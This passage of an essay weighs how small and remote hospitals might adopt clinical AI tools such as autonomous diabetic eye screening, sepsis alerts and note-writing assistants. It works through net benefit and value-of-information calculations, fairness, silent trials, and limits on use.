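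In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) compared autonomous screening with referral to an eye specialist in 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at an academic diabetes centre. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an examination, but only 22% of the referral group did within six months. They considered comparing the software with telemedicine instead, but left that to future studies. Their affiliations include Digital Diagnostics, which sells such software.

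Telemedicine can also do much better than referral. *An Innovative Australian Outreach Model of Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Remote Communities* (Glasson, Crossland and Larkins, 2015) describes a nurse and an Indigenous health worker who drove to 11 communities, each with 3 to 49 known diabetes patients. They photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a family doctor trained to grade them. Without any AI, the share of patients screened as often as guidelines advise rose from 16% to 66%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the first figure relies on patients' memories and the second covers only 92 of the 141 patients. Glasson and colleagues cite an earlier pilot in which family doctors grading images correctly identified 87% of patients with the disease and 95% of those without it, so software would not necessarily be more accurate.

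A tool can also replace a visit that would have found something else. In the Australian programme, 15% of screenings revealed another eye problem, most often a cataract. A patient whose software result shows no diabetic damage may skip the optometrist, who would have noticed the cataract.

### Unseen errors and the cost of delay

Staff can correct only the errors they notice. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a test at a community health centre in Moga, India. Specialists found swelling at the centre of the retina in 34 eyes, and the software detected it in about nine. Human graders also judged 50 eyes impossible to read, including 21 with cataracts, but the software produced a result for all 21. Without a second reader, staff would have had no reason to doubt any of these results.

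How much harm a delay causes depends on the disease. Sepsis can kill within days, but diabetic eye disease usually develops over years, and Australian guidelines advise a check every two years, or every year for people at high risk. Waiting a week for a distant doctor to read an eye photograph therefore does little harm, though someone who waits several years could lose their sight.

Another advantage of a same-day result is that patients are more likely to act on it. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients went to their referral appointment after an immediate AI result, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. Almost half of the first group still did not go. In Wolf and colleagues' trial, 16 of the 25 patients with a positive result saw a specialist, but the accuracy figures imply that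 about 15 of the 25 results were false alarms, which matter more when the specialist is a day's drive away.

### The trouble with waiting for proof

The first reason to hold back is that if nobody can tell how often a tool fails, remote patients may be the ones harmed by its undiscovered faults. Evidence from elsewhere may also be limited. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that prospective clinical trials support fewer than 10% of the AI devices approved by the FDA. A tool also becomes harder to remove once staff have arranged their work around it.

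The weak point of this case is the standard of proof it requires. The small hospital would need about twelve years to measure its sepsis tool's sensitivity precisely, and the supplier would probably replace the tool before then. The Australian eye service found sight-threatening disease in about seven screenings in almost three years, so it would need nearly 70 years for the same measurement. Requiring local proof before use therefore amounts to a permanent ban in such places. A ban may be right for a particular tool, but its supporters should acknowledge that it is permanent and defend it on that basis.

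People who demand proof that a tool works often do not demand it of current practice. A hospital with 20 sepsis cases a year cannot precisely measure what share of them its nurses catch, either. It makes more sense to ask whether the available evidence is good enough to choose between the tool and current practice, which can take far fewer cases than measuring accuracy precisely.

### Net benefit, worked through

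Net benefit puts a tool's hits and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × z/(1 − z)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients. The threshold z is the risk at which staff would be equally willing to act or not. If they would call the doctor at a 10% risk of sepsis, the weight z/(1 − z) is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which means they would accept nine false alarms to catch one case.

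In a year, the small hospital's tool flags 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis and 88 of the 880 without it.

1. True positives per patient are 16/900, or 0.0178.
2. False positives per patient are 88/900, or 0.0978. Multiplying by one ninth gives 0.0109.
3. The net benefit is 0.0178 − 0.0109, or 0.0069 per patient.

Over 900 patients, this net benefit is equivalent to catching about six extra cases with no false alarms. The tool does better than calling the doctor for nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, or for everybody, which has a net benefit of −0.086.

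The 88 false alarms offset the benefit of about ten true positives, so the tool has to catch roughly half of the sepsis cases to be better than no sepsis checks at all. The interval for its sensitivity, 58% to 92%, lies above that, so the hospital can be fairly confident that the tool is better, even after only 20 cases.

But suppose the hospital's nurses would have caught 13 of the 20 cases without the tool. The tool then catches four of the seven they would have missed and adds 80 false alarms. If each false alarm counts as 1/9 of a case, the tool's added benefit is 4 − 80/9, or about −5 cases a year, so the hospital would be better off without it. If staff considered a missed case much worse and would act at a 2% risk, each false alarm would count as only 1/49 of a case, and the added benefit would be about 2.4 cases a year.

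The same tool can therefore pass or fail depending on what staff compare it with and how serious they consider a false alarm. More data would help with the comparison, but the seriousness of a false alarm is a judgement, and a nurse working alone at night may reasonably make it differently from a large team. The calculation also assumes that somebody acts on every alert.

### What more information is worth

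A test is worth doing if it might change a decision for the better. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, show how to calculate the most it could be worth. They used a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack and supposed that researchers had tested it on only 500 patients. In that sample, using the model to choose who gets more aggressive treatment had a net benefit 0.0020 higher than treating everyone. But 500 patients could give the wrong answer, so they took these steps:

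1. Resample the 500 patients 10,000 times, to get 10,000 plausible versions of the truth.
2. In each version, find out which choice has the highest net benefit.
3. If it is the model, record a loss of zero. If it is treating everyone, record how much net benefit the model would lose by comparison.
4. Average the losses.

Treating everyone was better in 24% of the versions, and the average loss was 0.0005 per patient. This loss is the expected value of perfect information, the average gain from knowing for certain which choice is best. It equals one extra true positive for every 2,000 patients, or 400 across the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year.

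The figure is rough. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, got 0.00125 from another analysis of 500 patients from the same trial. They also estimated that testing the model on 1,000 more patients would provide about 80% of the value of perfect information, and that going beyond 4,000 would add little. At treatment thresholds of 5% and 10%, more information had no value because it would not have changed the decision.

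Suppose that perfect information about the sepsis tool is also worth 0.0005 true positives per patient. That would be 0.45 more true positives a year at the small hospital, which has 900 patients, and 9 at the large one, which has 18,000. If a study takes as many hours as a year of the checks described earlier, it would take 126 hours at the small hospital and about 378 at the large one. The small hospital would therefore do a third of the work for a twentieth of the benefit, spending 280 hours for each true positive gained per year, compared with 42 at the large one. Its actual figure would be even higher, because 20 cases would provide only part of the information.

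A small hospital acting alone could therefore sensibly spend its 126 hours on something else. If every small hospital does the same, nobody tests the tool in places like theirs. Yet the expected loss to each patient, 0.0005, is the same as at the large hospital.

Joint testing can be worthwhile because many hospitals can use the same result. If five small hospitals each spent 126 hours and shared what they learned with fifteen similar ones, 630 hours of work would benefit 18,000 patients a year. With perfect information, that would be 70 hours per true positive. Five hospitals would supply only 100 sepsis cases, so the real figure would be higher, but probably still well below 280. However, each hospital would rather use the results than do the testing, which is a reason for a hub, supplier or government to organise the work.

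*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* illustrates what pooling cases across sites can achieve. Specialists rechecked images from 4,537 patients at 45 sites, 38% of them from rural sites. They found 146 patients with one of the two most severe stages of the disease, an average of about three per site.

Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues argue that a hospital should use whichever option has the highest expected net benefit now, and that uncertainty should affect only whether it looks for more evidence. This is a serious challenge to holding back because the evidence is weak, but it works best if the hospital can easily reverse its decision later. If a tool would be hard to remove, waiting keeps the other options open, which has some value.

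### What fairness adds

Choosing where to test tools by the total number of true positives favours places with the most patients. Patients at a small hospital are then less likely to have a well-tested tool because few people live nearby.

If the small hospital spent as much per patient as the large one, it would get about 19 hours of checking a year, only enough to trace its transferred patients. Equal protection would cost nearly seven times as much per patient. Fairness is therefore a reason for suppliers or governments to pay for testing in small places, even if the same money would prevent more harm in a city. How much extra they should pay is a political decision that can't be calculated from the formula.

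Fairness also counts against a ban. Remote patients already have fewer services, and refusing them every tool without local proof could widen the gap.

Net benefit also leaves out who gains and who loses. Suppose a new tool catches four more cases among patients who live near the hospital and two fewer among those who travel a long way. It catches two more cases overall, but does worse for the people who were already worst served. A hospital could reject any tool that leaves a group worse off, though with so few cases it would have to read individual records to look for such losses.

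A remote clinic has more reason than a city clinic to let patients opt out of AI. Tara Haffner, a Hot Springs resident, told KFF Health News that she accepts AI for certain things but not for personal health care. In a city, she could look for another clinic. If the only other clinic is an hour away, her consent to AI at the local one is less free.

### Limits on use

A hospital can also choose something between full use and a ban. The table compares five limits by the shortage each one eases.

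| Limit | What it eases | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Use only tools whose output staff can verify at once | The need for many cases and later outcomes | Staff need time to check every output |
| Silent trial | The risk to patients while staff look for faults | It creates no events and takes staff time |
| Human confirmation before acting | The lack of outcomes, for false alarms | Missed cases remain invisible |
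| Fixed review date | The lack of a clear moment to decide | It adds no evidence |
| Conditions for stopping | The need for expert judgement in a crisis | Someone has to watch for them |

A silent trial runs an unchanging version of the tool, hidden from clinicians. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows how useful this can be for a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model's C-statistic fell from 0.90 in the original data to 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial. The main cause was the file format of the images, and the C-statistic rose to 0.85 after the researchers corrected it.

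The trial by Kwong and colleagues included 136 obstructed kidneys, far more than a small site would see. But at the chosen threshold, the faulty model flagged all 523 kidneys, which a small clinic would have noticed within the first dozen or so patients. Finding the cause would have been harder, since Kwong and colleagues first tried adjusting for the infants' ages and for which kidney was affected.

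*DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models inside a hospital's records, notes that developers sometimes choose which patients to build a model on by using facts that nobody could have known when the prediction was due. Silent running can reveal this fault too.

Small sites can run a simple check on tools that give advice. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors in Singapore made their usual decisions before asking a chatbot the same questions. They then recorded whether its advice matched what they had agreed with the senior doctor. This check doesn't depend on rare events, but it measures only agreement, and the chatbot and the clinicians could both be wrong.

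A silent trial cannot show what happens when people respond to a tool. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial cannot directly establish whether a tool reduces workload. Practical problems may also appear only in live use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a language model that advised clinicians in Kenya. Researchers who watched the clinicians at work found that slow computer systems were delaying the advice, a problem that earlier testing had not revealed.

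*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations and no formal guidelines for them. Relatively few of the evaluations reported checking the tool's output against what clinicians found in the same patients. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidelines, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. A small hospital could meet that requirement if the rule specified a period and a list of faults to look for, but a minimum number of events could become another permanent ban, because the hospital might never see enough cases.

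Review dates and stopping conditions work best if staff agree on them before the tool goes live. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends preset criteria, named owners and a way to return to the previous arrangement at every stage. It also says that a successful silent run is not enough to justify live use. A small hospital could also decide to switch the tool off on the review date unless someone makes the case for keeping it. Support for such rules comes mostly from reasoning, however. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire AI tools.

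### Three tools

The three tools below call for quite different decisions.

| | Note-writing assistant | Sepsis alert | Autonomous eye screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main alternative | The doctor writes the note | Nurses watch for sepsis | Telemedicine, referral or nothing |
| Can staff verify the output? | Yes, if they read it | Alerts yes, missed cases no | Only if someone reads the image |
| Harm from a short delay | Small | Large | Usually small |
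| Reasonable use | Now, with every note read | In addition to usual checks | With a distant doctor reading every image |

**The note-writing assistant** is the easiest to accept. The argument about having no service hardly applies, since the doctor can always write the note, so the benefit is mainly time. If the tool saves three minutes on a note and a careful check takes two, the doctor gains one minute. The main danger is that doctors will be tempted to skip the check, which would triple the gain. For the first week, a clinic could have doctors write their own notes and then compare them with the tool's. It could also agree to pause the tool if a signed note is found to omit a drug allergy. Doctors who have no time to read the notes should not use the tool.

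**The sepsis alert** is harder to judge because its missed cases are hidden. The hospital can limit the danger by having nurses continue their usual sepsis checks on every patient, whatever the tool's score. A case the tool missed would then leave the patient no worse off than before, provided staff did not become less watchful. Staff would have to handle about two alerts a week, most of them false.

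A one-month silent trial would expose faults in the data and produce about nine alerts, enough to estimate roughly how many come at night. A longer trial would add few sepsis cases, and some of those patients might have benefited from a warning that nobody saw. After the trial, the hospital could use the tool during the hours when someone can respond, then review it after a year or at the next update. It could stop earlier if the running count of missed cases reached its limit. Even then, nobody could promise patients a benefit, because studies of how such tools affect care are still scarce, according to *Progress in sepsis prediction models*.

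Autonomous eye screening saves little work in a very small population. The Australian service carried out 218 screenings in nearly three years, or about 80 a year. If a doctor needs five minutes for each patient's images, reading all of them takes less than seven hours a year. A clinic could use the software to give patients a same-day result and have a distant doctor read every image soon afterwards.

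Checking only a sample would find far fewer missed cases. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a programme that reviews a random 10% of negative results, which is sensible for a large programme. But if the software caught 87% of sight-threatening cases in the Australian communities, it would miss about one every three years, and a 10% sample would find one of those misses about every 30 years.

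If no doctor can read the images, the only alternative to the software may be to leave them unread, which makes using it easier to justify. The manufacturer of the first approved system accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This could help a patient after an error is found, but it would not help anyone find the error. The clinic would still need to book treatment for people with positive results and tell the others when they next need a full eye examination.
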